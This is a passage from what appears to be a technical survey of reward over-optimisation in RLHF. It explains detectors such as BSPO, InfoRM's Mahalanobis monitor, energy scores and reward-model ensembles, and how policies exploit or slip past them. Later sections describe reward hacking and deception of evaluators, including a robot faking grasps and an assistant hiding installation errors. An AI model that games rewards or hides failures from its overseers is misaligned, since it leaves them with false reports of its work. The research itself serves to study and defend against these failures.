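For a reward model that scores text, the detector can be a language model fitted to the responses that people compared. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen et al., 2025) builds such a detector into a training method called Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO). This is an unusually direct test of using a density filter to protect a reward model, because the detector is fitted to the reward model's own training data and the policy learns to avoid text that the detector flags.

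### Tokens as actions

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. BSPO treats each token as an action a. The state s is the prompt plus the text so far, and the next state is s with the new token added. The reward model scores only the finished response, so every token except the last earns zero reward. A robot's world model can mispredict the next state, but here the next state is known exactly, so the main possible source of error is the reward.

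The behaviour distribution β(a|s) is the probability that token a follows text s in the reward model's training data. Dai and colleagues call a token supported if β(a|s) is above zero, and a response supported if all its tokens are. One out-of-place token is therefore enough to make a response OOD. A filter on average log-likelihood could easily miss such a token, because in a response of 200 tokens, a single token with a probability of one in a million lowers the average by only about 0.07.

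This definition would flag nothing in practice. A language model computes probabilities with a softmax, which takes the exponential of each token's score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials for all tokens. Exponentials are always positive, so every token has a probability above zero and every response is supported.

BSPO's implementation therefore counts a token as supported only if β(a|s) exceeds 0.0001. Dai and colleagues present this cutoff as an allowance for errors in the learned β, but it also means that a token can occur in the data and still count as unsupported, for example if it follows a given text once in 20,000 times.

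### One network for both predictions

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score. Dai and colleagues keep both layers on top of a shared network, which they call ScoreLM. Its training loss, averaged over the data, is

−log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected)) − α log β(a|s),

where R is the predicted reward and σ turns the difference in rewards into a probability, as in the Atari experiments. The second term trains the network to predict the next token, and its weight α is 0.01. ScoreLM predicted preferences about as well as ordinary reward models of the same size, and it adds almost no computation.

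A reward model can ignore the features that make an input strange, but a network it shares with a language model is less likely to lose them, because predicting the next token requires much more information about the text than predicting a score does. A bigger concern is that the network has already learned from a vast amount of other text. With such a small α, β may still give a fairly high probability to fluent text unlike anything in the reward data, which would make the reference distribution wider than the distribution of labelled responses.

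### Penalising unsupported tokens

BSPO does not alter the reward model's score. It changes the estimated value of each token, which is the total reward that the policy can expect after choosing it. Reinforcement learning usually computes this value by repeating an update called the Bellman operator. BSPO's version is

- Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ × average of Q(s′, a′) under the policy, if a is supported;
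- Q(s, a) ← Q_min, if a is unsupported.

Here s′ is the text after adding token a, a′ is the next token, and γ is a discount factor. Q_min is the lowest value any token could have. As with MOReL's HALT state, the penalty spreads backwards to earlier choices that are likely to lead to unfamiliar choices.

Dai and colleagues prove that repeating the update always leads to the same values. Unsupported tokens end up with the value Q_min, and supported tokens never exceed their ordinary value. A policy that always chooses the token with the highest value therefore uses only supported tokens. For such a policy, the values of supported tokens equal their ordinary values. Alternating between the two steps raises the expected reward until the policy is the best one that uses only supported tokens.

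A small example shows the steps. Someone asks whether it will rain, and the language model can give three answers of two tokens each.

| Answer | Reward model's score | True reward | β of the second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably not | 2 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Probably ★ | 8 | −5 | 0.00001 |
| No idea | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Both first tokens, "Probably" and "No", are supported. After "Probably", the policy initially chooses "not" and "★" equally often. Without discounting, the ordinary value of "Probably" is (2 + 8)/2 = 5 and that of "No" is 1, so ordinary training leads to "Probably ★".

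BSPO sets the value of "★" to −15, the number Dai and colleagues use in their experiments. The value of "Probably" is then (2 − 15)/2 = −6.5, so the policy switches to "No", although "Probably" leads to a better supported answer. The same update also makes the policy choose "not" after "Probably". This raises the value of "Probably" to 2 in the next round, and the policy settles on "Probably not".

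The guarantee assumes exact values for every possible text, which no network can supply. It also covers improvement only in the reward that the reward model predicts. If the reward model had given "No idea" a score of 3, BSPO would have trained the language model to give that answer, because every token in it is supported.

### Does the reward model fail on unsupported text?

BSPO is useful only if the reward model makes more mistakes on unsupported responses. To test this, Dai and colleagues trained a policy without BSPO and collected the responses it wrote during training. They paired each response with the initial model's answer to the same prompt, then checked whether the reward model preferred the better of the two.

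A larger "gold" reward model, rather than people, labelled which response was better. This is common in research on over-optimisation because people cannot label every stage of training. The gold model had 8 billion parameters and was trained on 57,000 preference pairs. It then relabelled 30,000 examples, which were used to train the smaller reward models that the policies would optimise.

The table shows how often the two reward models agreed in three runs with different random seeds.

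| Run | Supported responses | Unsupported responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.91% | 58.10% |
| 2 | 71.56% | 62.25% |
| 3 | 74.81% | 59.01% |

The paper's main text gives figures only for the first run, which had the largest gap between supported and unsupported responses. Across all three runs, agreement averaged about 74% on supported responses and 60% on unsupported ones; guessing would give 50%. Agreement on supported responses was comparable to agreement on the reward model's ordinary test set.

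The support test therefore picks out responses on which the reward model is less reliable, but the unsupported tokens may not cause the errors. Unsupported responses became more common during training, so they come disproportionately from policies that had already adapted to the reward model. Responses also grew longer, and a longer response has more chances to contain an unsupported token. The reward model might be unreliable on long, heavily optimised responses for other reasons.

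### Training results

The main experiments trained Alpaca-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. All four models are small by current standards. Dai and colleagues combined BSPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in one update. They compared this combination with five alternatives: PPO alone, PPO with a penalty for moving away from the initial model, PPO with a cap on the predicted reward, and two methods that combine four reward models.

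The reward model's score rose under every method. The gold model's score fell in most of the other runs as training continued, but with BSPO it kept rising at all three sizes and ended highest. Unsupported tokens became much more common when the other methods began to over-optimise, but stayed rare under BSPO. PPO's responses grew almost to the maximum length, while BSPO's stayed moderate without explicit length control.

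In another experiment, the reward model learned from the original preference data rather than the gold model's labels, and the language model GPT-4o judged the responses. The table shows how often each trained policy beat the initial model.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score from four reward models | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

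BSPO was the only method that continued to improve in GPT-4o's evaluations. These are better evidence than the gold model's scores alone, since GPT-4o did not produce the reward model's labels in the main dataset or share its architecture by design. But GPT-4o is also a model, and no people judged the responses in any of the experiments.

BSPO also avoided over-optimisation on a smaller dataset and when the researchers added 15% label noise, though the noise lowered every method's final quality. With a minimum reward of −10, penalising unsupported tokens with values of −10, −15, −20 and −25 gave similar results.

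### Rare but good text

BSPO can penalize good answers that need unusual words, such as the name of a rare disease or a phrase in a language that the reward data hardly cover. It gives such a token the same penalty as a meaningless symbol, even if the reward model would have scored the answer correctly.

The problem grows with response length. Suppose the tokens below the cutoff have a combined probability of 0.1% at every step. A 500-token response drawn from β would then contain at least one of them 39% of the time. BSPO penalises the individual token rather than discarding the whole response, but it would still discourage some choices that occur in ordinary text.

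Dai and colleagues partly answer this with their theorem that the values of supported tokens do not change once the policy is supported. They contrast their method with methods that lower the reward of familiar responses as well as unfamiliar ones. But a rare token below the cutoff is unsupported by definition, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Their test of the cutoff is more relevant. BSPO worked well with cutoffs of 0.0001, 0.00001 and 0.000001, and improved more slowly with 0.001 and 0.0000001. They suggest that the highest cutoff wrongly excludes some acceptable tokens and that the lowest allows some unfamiliar ones. The method thus tolerates a hundredfold range of cutoffs on average across general prompts, but it could still do worse on specialist questions, where rare words matter most.

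The prompt can also be unfamiliar. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that for some prompts, the reward model may not be reliable on any response. Avoiding unsupported tokens cannot help in those cases, and the system would need some way to defer.

### Distance from the initial policy

The usual remedy for over-optimisation is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective, which is to maximise

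average predicted reward − λ KL(π‖π₀).

Here π is the policy, π₀ is a fixed reference model, usually the initial policy, and λ is the penalty's weight. The divergence is the average of log π(y) − log π₀(y) over responses y that the policy generates. Developers estimate it by sampling a response and summing the differences in log-probability across its tokens, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows. If a response has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under π₀ and 1 in 10 under π, the value averaged for that response is log 100, or about 4.6.

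No term in this formula involves the reward model's training data. The penalty can therefore discourage a response that people labelled many times if the initial policy rarely produces it, and can allow an unlabelled response that the initial policy produces often.

*GARDO*, a paper on image generators, makes a related point about the ideal solution. *GARDO* (2025) gives the best policy under a KL penalty as

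π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(R(y)/λ).

If two outputs are equally likely under π₀, their relative probability after training depends only on their predicted rewards. If they are equally good but the reward model overrates one by 3 points, then with λ = 1 that output becomes about 20 times as likely as the other. In theory, BSPO converges to the supported response with the highest predicted reward, so it depends even more on the reward model being right about familiar text.

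Dai and colleagues tried several weights for the KL penalty. BSPO moved further from the initial policy without over-optimising, while the penalised policies began to over-optimise at shorter distances. Moving away from the initial policy is not always a bad sign. The RLHF Book lecture describes as healthy a run with no KL penalty in which the divergence and an automatically checkable reward both rose.

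It is hard to tell exactly how much of BSPO's success comes from the support test, because the published pseudo-code also includes a KL penalty and the listed settings omit its weight. Dai and colleagues say their comparison with the KL-only method was fair.

### Anchoring image and video generators to data

KL penalties have a mixed record in image generation as well. *PRDP* (2024) used a reward model that scored images by appearance, regardless of the prompt. A generator trained without a KL penalty produced similar images for every prompt, while one trained with PRDP, which includes the penalty, still followed the prompts. *iADD* (2026) found that a KL penalty reduced reward hacking but also limited performance.

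*Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng et al., 2025) attributes part of the problem to the direction of the divergence. The standard penalty, the reverse KL, averages over the policy's outputs, while the forward KL, KL(data‖π), averages over reference data. To illustrate the difference, we can compare two policies when the reference data are 50% street scenes, 49.9% forests and 0.1% glitches.

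| Policy | Streets | Forests | Glitches | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.68 | 2.75 |
| Glitchy | 35% | 35% | 30% | 1.46 | 0.35 |

Reverse KL penalises the glitchy policy more than the narrow one, because the glitchy policy often produces outputs that are rare in the data. Forward KL penalises the narrow policy more, because that policy hardly ever produces forests, which are common in the data. Reverse KL therefore looks like the better defence against strange outputs.

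However, reverse KL penalises glitches heavily only if the reference model gives them a low probability. In the table, glitches contribute 0.3 × log(0.3/0.001) = 1.71 to the glitchy policy's penalty, but they would contribute nothing if the reference model wrongly gave them a probability of 30%. Ye and colleagues argue that such errors occur because optimising for reward leads the policy to images on which the reference model had little training. Small differences at each denoising step can also add up to a large shift. When Ye and colleagues gave the penalty a large weight, the measured divergence levelled off, but unrealistic noise still appeared in the videos after further training.

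Their method, DDRL, trains the generator to earn reward and to denoise reference data in the usual way. The denoising is equivalent to reducing the forward KL, and it never requires evaluating the reference model on the policy's outputs. Changing only the divergence would change the ideal policy, so DDRL also transforms the reward. The ideal policy is then proportional to the data distribution times exp(R/λ), the same form as in *GARDO*, so DDRL can still favour an overrated image that is common in the data. Its advantage is a more reliable training signal.

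Ye and colleagues tested DDRL on video generators with 2 billion and 14 billion parameters. Fifteen researchers compared videos without knowing which method made each one, and cast about 9,600 votes. DDRL raised the predicted reward, and voters preferred its videos to those from the original model and two competing methods. One competing method, DanceGRPO, often got higher rewards with oversaturated videos that followed the prompt less closely.

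Extra training on good videos might explain part of this gain. It is less likely to explain all of it, given a test on still images that used the original generator's own samples as reference data. The reward in that test measured how accurately an image displayed requested words. DDRL raised it from 0.566 to 0.823, while DanceGRPO reached 0.846 and FlowGRPO, which uses reverse KL, reached 0.845. Voters still favoured DDRL's images over FlowGRPO's by 22 percentage points and over DanceGRPO's by 53.

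DDRL's reference data are examples of realistic or typical outputs, and they may differ from the data used to train the reward model. Ye and colleagues assume that the reward model is accurate near real images and videos. BSPO assumes only that the reward model is accurate near the responses it was trained on.

The denoising loss may also help detect reward model exploitation. Ye and colleagues observed that when a trained generator's loss on the data rose by more than 10%, most of its outputs exploited the reward model. They offer this as a rule of thumb and say they have not found a reliable automatic test.

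## Measuring drift in the reward model's own representation

BSPO checks the tokens of a response, but a detector can instead check how the reward model represents that response internally. Before it outputs a score, a reward model converts the text into a list of numbers, called features or a latent representation. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) present InfoRM, a reward model whose features are meant to allow this check. They fit a bell curve to the features of responses from the starting policy, then flag later responses whose features fall far from it. The detector monitors for drift while a language model trains on the reward model's scores.

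### A reward model with a bottleneck

An ordinary reward model may rely on any detail that happens to predict the labels in its training data, such as a response's length. InfoRM limits how much detail the features can hold by maximising

I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y).

In this information bottleneck objective, X is the text, S is its latent representation, and Y is the label showing which of two responses people preferred. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term favours features that predict the label. The second, weighted by β, penalises features for anything else they record about the text.

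Mutual information is too hard to compute for text, so the researchers optimise a bound on it. An encoder, which is a language model with an extra layer, outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of 128 or 256 numbers. The system draws S from these bell curves, and a small network predicts the reward R from S. The loss for each pair of responses is

−log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected)) + β × (KL(preferred) + KL(rejected)),

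where each KL term measures how far a response's bell curves are from standard ones. A feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every response costs nothing and carries no information. A feature with mean 1 or −1 and standard deviation 0.5 costs 0.82 nats per response. With β = 0.1, this adds 0.16 to the loss for each pair. Random guessing gives a preference loss of 0.69, so the encoder should keep this feature only if it makes predictions noticeably better.

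InfoRM resembles a variational autoencoder, but its decoder predicts a reward instead of reconstructing the text. It therefore cannot generate responses, and the only density model is the bell curve that the researchers fit to its features afterwards.

The bottleneck made reward models slightly more accurate on unfamiliar comparisons. On the RewardBench benchmark, accuracy rose from 64.9% to 68.7% with Llama2-7B and from 77.3% to 78.5% with Qwen2.5-7B. On familiar data, accuracy was about the same either way.

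### From distance to an outlier share

InfoRM uses D², the squared Mahalanobis distance, to measure how far a response's features have moved. One of the lunar-landing detectors applied the same measure to sensor readings. Here, the mean and covariance come from the features of the starting policy's responses. If those features are normally distributed in d dimensions, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. This gives a p-value, the probability that a response from the starting policy would be at least this far from the centre. InfoRM flags responses with p below 0.01, and the share it flags is the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP).

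In two dimensions, p = exp(−D²/2), so the cutoff is D² = 9.21. For uncorrelated features with mean zero, as assumed in the table, D² is the sum of each squared feature divided by its variance.

| Features | Variance of each feature | D² | p | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 1 and 1 | 10 | 0.0067 | Yes |
| (3, 1) | 4 and 1 | 3.25 | 0.197 | No |
| (1, 3) | 4 and 1 | 9.25 | 0.0098 | Yes |

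All three points are equally far from the centre in ordinary distance. The second passes because the starting policy's own responses often vary that much in the first direction. In a test with Llama2-7B, Mahalanobis distance separated exploitative responses from normal ones, but ordinary distance and cosine distance (based on the angle between feature vectors) did not.

The test flags about 1% of responses even if the policy has not changed, so MOP's baseline is about 1%. An MOP of 7% would mean that about 6% of responses had moved beyond the cutoff, assuming the rest had not changed.

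The real baseline could differ. Miao and colleagues make the features closer to a bell curve by keeping only samples inside a high-probability region. If a developer did this in two dimensions, keeping the inner 95% of responses and computing the covariance from those alone, the covariance would shrink by 16% and the test would flag 2.1% of unchanged responses. Miao and colleagues also apply a mapping that makes outliers easier to distinguish. Ranking each distance against those of held-out responses, as conformal tests do, would avoid relying on the chi-squared formula.

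The test becomes less sensitive to a shift in one feature as the number of features grows. With 128 features, an ordinary response has a D² of about 128, and the cutoff is 168. An otherwise typical response would have to move about 6.4 standard deviations in one direction to have an even chance of being flagged, compared with 2.9 in two dimensions. The test also flags only large distances, so a policy that gave almost the same bland answer to every prompt could have an MOP of zero if that answer's features were near the centre.

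### Penalising distance during training

Miao and colleagues also use the distance as a penalty, which they call IBL, short for information bottleneck latent regularisation. The policy maximises

predicted reward − γD,

where γ is the penalty's weight. They show that, under simplifying assumptions, this is equivalent to pessimism: the policy maximises the lowest reward that any plausible reward model would assign. One assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of the features. Another is that the responses people compared came from the starting policy.

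The second assumption does not match the main experiments. The starting policies were trained on ShareGPT conversations, while the reward models were trained on preference datasets Anthropic had already published. A small distance therefore means a response resembles the starting policy's responses, which may differ from the ones people labelled.

The penalty has a weakness under the first assumption. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the predicted reward was x − 0.25, and a penalty based on log density stopped the optimiser at a finite value of x because it grew with the square of x. IBL grows only in proportion to distance, so using it instead makes the total x − 0.25 − γ|x|. If γ is below 1, the total keeps rising as x grows, and if γ is above 1, the best choice is x = 0. No weight makes the optimiser stop at x = 2, where the true reward is highest. InfoRM's reward is not exactly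 linear, and a language model cannot produce every combination of features, so a real policy can settle somewhere in between.

### Tests on four language models

Miao and colleagues trained Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and compared responses from before and after training on 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled a response as exploitative if it was very repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. In every setting, exploitative responses had much larger Mahalanobis distances than normal ones. They show this in plots instead of reporting an AUROC or the share of exploitative responses that the test detected.

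When a policy was trained with an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. It stayed much lower with InfoRM, and lower still with IBL. The IBL result is weak evidence of better behaviour, because IBL directly reduces the distance that MOP measures.

Win rates provide a more independent test. GPT-4 compared responses from policies trained with InfoRM and IBL against responses from policies trained with InfoRM alone or with a KL penalty instead. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the IBL policy won and lost; the rest were ties.

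| Language model | No penalty, helpfulness | No penalty, harmlessness | KL penalty, helpfulness | KL penalty, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.2 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 16.3 | 57.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 24.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.8 / 20.8 | 43.6 / 17.9 | 62.4 / 16.8 | 32.0 / 26.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5 / 19.4 | 42.0 / 20.3 | 50.7 / 15.9 | 33.3 / 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5 / 28.1 | 34.8 / 19.6 | 51.2 / 17.0 | 31.6 / 27.5 |

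IBL helped most on harmlessness prompts, where policies trained with InfoRM alone still exploited the reward model to some extent. Its advantage over the KL penalty was largest on helpfulness prompts, probably because the KL penalty keeps a policy close to its starting point even where the reward model is reliable. InfoRM was consistently better than the usual approach, an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, only when combined with IBL. Without IBL, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B lost slightly more harmlessness comparisons against that approach than they won.

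MOP can also detect problems when a policy is trained on a different reward model. In one test, Llama2-7B was trained on an ordinary reward model while InfoRM monitored its responses, and training stopped early when MOP indicated a problem. The resulting policy did better on two datasets than policies trained for the full run or with a KL penalty. Stopping when responses became unusually long might also have worked, since verbosity was a common exploit.

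An earlier version of the method, in *InfoRM* (2024), used a different warning signal. It grouped the trained policy's responses into clusters, measured the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest response by the starting policy, and summed these distances, weighted by cluster size. With an ordinary reward model, this sum jumped between steps 600 and 700. *InfoRM* acknowledges that the signal arrives with some delay and requires generating responses to a test set.

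### How far the GPT-4 labels can be trusted

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), which has the same lead author, compared GPT-4's labels with human judgement. Two annotators reviewed 200 dialogue responses using similar written criteria, and GPT-4 agreed with them on 97.5%. This suggests that the labels are not arbitrary, but if only 10 of the 200 responses were exploitative, GPT-4 could have missed half of them and still reached 97.5%.

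GPT-4 could not reliably identify exploitative summaries, so the researchers used InfoRM to label them. The annotators agreed with InfoRM on 95% of another 200 cases. This is more direct evidence for the detector because it compares InfoRM's labels with human judgments, but the number of exploitative cases is again uncertain.

The labelling criteria are a bigger limitation than GPT-4's accuracy. The three criteria are repetition, needless refusal and irrelevance, which any careful reader can spot. A fluent answer with a persuasive falsehood would count as normal under all three, whether GPT-4 or a person applied them. The criteria also do not require the reward model to have overrated the response. The tests therefore support the claim that InfoRM detects several common and obvious exploits, but provide little evidence about exploits that would also fool the judge.

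GPT-4 also judged the win rates, so a preference it shares with the reward model could make a policy look better than it is. The 2024 paper partly avoids this problem with simulations that used a larger "gold" reward model, as BSPO's tests did. InfoRM prevented over-optimisation in these simulations even with 25% of the labels reversed. But the simulations tested the reward model, not the outlier detector.

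### Density of inputs or density of features

Like BSPO, a density model of raw text can flag a good response because it contains an unusual word. A density model of features can ignore such details if the reward model ignores them too. Rescaling or rotating the features also leaves the distance unchanged, because the covariance changes to match. This partly answers Le Lan and Dinh's objection that density depends on the coordinates used, although a nonlinear transformation could still change which responses look unusual.

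Measuring drift in the reward model's features cannot detect anything that those features leave out. If a true answer and a false answer have the same features, they receive the same reward and the same distance. An information bottleneck may make this worse, because it removes details that did not help predict preferences in the training data, even if those details become important later.

A feature detector therefore catches some reward-model errors better than others. Suppose one feature measures how confident an answer sounds. If the policy's answers become far more confident than any in the reference data, the reward model has to extrapolate, and the detector can raise an alarm. But suppose confident answers were usually correct in the labelled data, and the policy learns to sound equally confident when it is wrong. The detector then misses the error, because the features are still familiar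 even though their relationship to quality has changed.

Miao and colleagues also examined an ordinary reward model. Its features were more scattered than InfoRM's, and outliers did not reliably correspond to exploitative responses. They conclude that MOP and IBL work only with InfoRM's features. A developer could not simply add this test to an existing reward model, but could run InfoRM beside it as a separate monitor.

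*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) nevertheless got useful results from an ordinary reward model's features. It studied best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and the system selects the one with the highest reward. The researchers trained a small network to predict the reward model's features for typical answers. They used the network's error on a new answer as a measure of the answer's unfamiliarity, and subtracted a multiple of that error from the reward. The table shows how often the selected answer was correct when N was 512.

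| Selection by | GSM8K, school mathematics | MATH-500, harder mathematics | BigBench-Hard, varied reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Familiarity only | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

These tasks have known answers, so the results do not depend on an AI judge. On the two harder tasks, the system did best without the reward model, which shows how misleading the reward had become. The small network had trained only on GSM8K answers, so its familiarity score carried over to other tasks. Part of its success may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model favoured a long, wrong answer that did not follow the required format, while the familiarity score favoured a short, correct one that did.

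Accuracy on GSM8K never exceeded 74.9% at N = 512 when the features came from a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model. This suggests that the reward model's features contain useful information, but Yu and colleagues did not compare them with the density of the raw text. They also found that larger prediction networks matched the features more closely but selected slightly worse answers, because they also predicted unfamiliar features well. Similarly, image models that fitted their training data better were sometimes worse at detecting images from other datasets.

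Features can also separate two sets of data so sharply that a detector becomes useless as a filter. *CoRe* (2026) mixed real and generated videos and found that, in a video reward model's feature space, only 1.3% of each sample's nearest neighbours came from the other group. Many generated videos lay beyond the highest-scoring real ones, in a region without training labels, and all received high rewards. A detector fitted to the real videos would probably flag almost every generated video, good or bad. InfoRM avoids this by using the starting policy's outputs as its reference, but it then cannot detect that those outputs were unfamiliar to the reward model from the start.

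### Familiarity from the reward alone

Some detectors need only the reward model's outputs. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, adapted the energy score, a standard method for image classifiers. For two responses with rewards R₀ and R₁, the score is

−log(exp(R₀) + exp(R₁)).

A higher energy means the pair looks less familiar. The researchers chose this score partly because companies often do not release a reward model's training data or internal features.

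One study tested a reward model on English summaries, then translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. The false-alarm rates are measured at a threshold that flags 95% of the translated examples.

| Translated part | Reward model's accuracy | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – | – |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 0.631 | 71.5% |
| Responses | 65.7% | 0.728 | 71.5% |
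| Both | 64.4% | 0.771 | 60.2% |

The energy score detected unfamiliar responses better than unfamiliar prompts, and unfamiliar responses also reduced accuracy more. Randomly replacing, adding or deleting a few words in the responses made the reward model overconfident, but with larger changes its confidence fell to match its accuracy. Mild shifts may therefore be more dangerous, because neither the model's confidence nor the energy score is a clear sign of them.

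The energy score is poorly suited to detecting reward over-optimisation. A pair of responses with rewards of 1 and 0 has an energy of −1.31, and a pair with rewards of 8 and 0 has an energy of −8.00. Lower energy is meant to indicate familiar data, so a response that the reward model greatly overrates makes the pair look more familiar. A policy that maximises predicted reward would also lower the energy, so this detector would be least likely to flag the responses that optimisation favours.

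Rewards for different prompts also aren't directly comparable, because preference training uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Adding 5 to both rewards leaves the training loss unchanged but lowers the energy by 5, so differences in energy between prompts may be partly arbitrary.

### Disagreement between reward models

In 2023, Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. tested whether ensembles of reward models could reduce over-optimisation. A system can combine the models' rewards by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose three models give an ordinary response rewards of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, and an exploitative one 0, 1 and 8. Using the average selects the exploitative response (3 against 2), while using the lowest reward selects the ordinary one (1.8 against 0). But if all three models give the exploitative response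 an 8, every rule selects it. According to *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, early results showed that ensembles slowed reward hacking but did not prevent it.

InfoRM with IBL did better than ensembles in Miao and colleagues' tests. With Mistral-7B, it won 61.9% of helpfulness comparisons against a policy trained on the lowest reward in an ensemble, and lost 14.3%. With Llama3-8B, it won 37.8% and lost 20.9%.

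Distance from the training data can fall while ensemble disagreement rises. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studied policies trained directly on preference data under constraints of different strengths. Under stronger constraints, the policies' responses were closer to the reward model's training data in feature space, but disagreement within an ensemble was higher. The paper attributes this partly to the low diversity of the responses. The result may also depend on the choice of distance measure. The paper used the angle between a response's features and the average of the training data, and Miao and colleagues found this kind of measure uninformative in InfoRM.

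*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* introduces Adv-RM, which searches for failures using disagreement between reward models. It trains a policy to write responses that one reward model rates above the starting policy's average and another rates very low. Over 80% of its attacks against three leading reward models succeeded. Successful responses included text without punctuation and text with random words in the middle. The researchers added about 1,000 such responses to the reward model's training data as rejected examples. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer worked, and a policy could train for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared.

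The same study measured how well disagreement predicts response quality, as judged by a larger reward model. On the starting policy's responses, the correlation was −0.05, so disagreement barely predicted quality. On the adversarial responses, it was −0.70. A penalty that applies to every response may therefore add noise to ordinary training, while an alarm for extreme disagreement could still be useful. The −0.70 correlation may overstate how well such an alarm would work, because Adv-RM searched for responses that the second reward model rated low. A policy that optimises only the first reward model might find flaws that both models share.

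*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) combines this kind of search with a learned detector. One policy looks for exploits in a fixed reward model while a second network, the auditor, learns to recognise them from the reward model's features. During later training, the auditor reduces the reward for responses that look exploitative. Unlike InfoRM's bell curve, the auditor learns from examples of exploits, so it could flag an exploit whose features lie close to those of normal responses. It may still miss exploits unlike those the first policy found.

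## Realistic observations that still earn the wrong reward

A detector of unfamiliar observations cannot help when an ordinary-looking observation is misleading. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot trained on people's comparisons of video clips. The robot was supposed to grasp objects, but it learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it.

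The reward model may have predicted people's choices perfectly. The error was in the labels, so more labels of the same kind would have reinforced it. In the Atari experiments, continued labelling corrected exploits because the annotator consulted the true score. In the grasping task, the annotators saw only the video, and each new round of labels could add more fake grasps to the training data. A generative model fitted to those clips would have assigned fake grasps a high likelihood. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

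### Two states, one observation

Let O(s) be the observation that the world produces in state s. If O(s₁) = O(s₂), then any detector D that receives only the observation gives D(O(s₁)) = D(O(s₂)). A larger model or more training data cannot change this. If the detector is randomized, it is equally likely to raise an alarm in either state, so its AUROC for telling them apart is 0.5.

A reward model also cannot distinguish a real grasp from a fake that looks the same, so the best it can do is predict their average reward. Suppose that 95% of the labelled images that look like a grasp show a real one, worth 1, and the rest show a fake, worth 0. Even with correct labels, the reward model should give all these images 0.95. If the robot can fake a grasp in 90% of attempts but achieve a real one in only 30%, faking earns an average of 0.855 and trying for a real one earns 0.285. The robot therefore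 learns to fake grasps, and its true reward falls to zero.

The proof applies only to identical observations. OpenAI's real and fake grasps may have differed in details that people could not interpret, such as the apparent size of the hand. A detector could in principle use such details, but a density model is not trained to give them special weight.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses training in which people see only part of what happened. In the paper's model, people form a belief about the underlying states from what they observe, and judge the observation by the average return under that belief. Standard training does not account for this step and learns a policy whose behaviour looks as good as possible to them.

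"When Your AIs Deceive You" considers the case where each state always produces the same observation. It proves that a policy that looks best to human evaluators but is not truly optimal must have at least one of two faults, compared with a truly optimal policy that does not look best. The first is deceptive inflation, where the policy looks better partly because people overrate it more. The second is overjustification, where the policy sacrifices true reward and people underrate it less, for example because it prints a long log to show that it did the work.

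Their example of deceptive inflation is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. A failed installation with hidden errors leaves the same log as no attempt at all. If no attempt is worth 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6, an evaluator who thinks a silent log conceals a failure with probability p rates that log −6p. Hiding the error then looks better than showing it whenever p is below 5/6, although it is worse. A density filter would accept the silent log because nothing in it is unusual. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) notes that evaluators of language-model agents often rely on partial evidence because inspecting every action is costly.

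Lang and colleagues propose including the evaluator's beliefs in the reward-learning process. In four small tests with a simulated evaluator, this method found the best policy three times, while standard training never did. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback left the true returns ambiguous in that test too. For example, a successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the evaluator considers both cases equally likely, raising the return of one by 10 and lowering the other by 10 changes none of the evaluator's choices, so no amount of feedback can determine the two returns separately.

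Because people do not hold beliefs about every possible sequence of states, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs as features, such as whether the hand is holding the ball. If training accounts for an evaluator's false belief that the hand is holding the ball, it can treat the praise as support for holding the ball rather than for blocking the camera. The paper suggests using large pretrained models to approximate people's beliefs, but presents no experiments. The correction would still require information about whether the hand is holding the ball, which a reward model cannot determine from the same camera image alone.

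### Adding sensors

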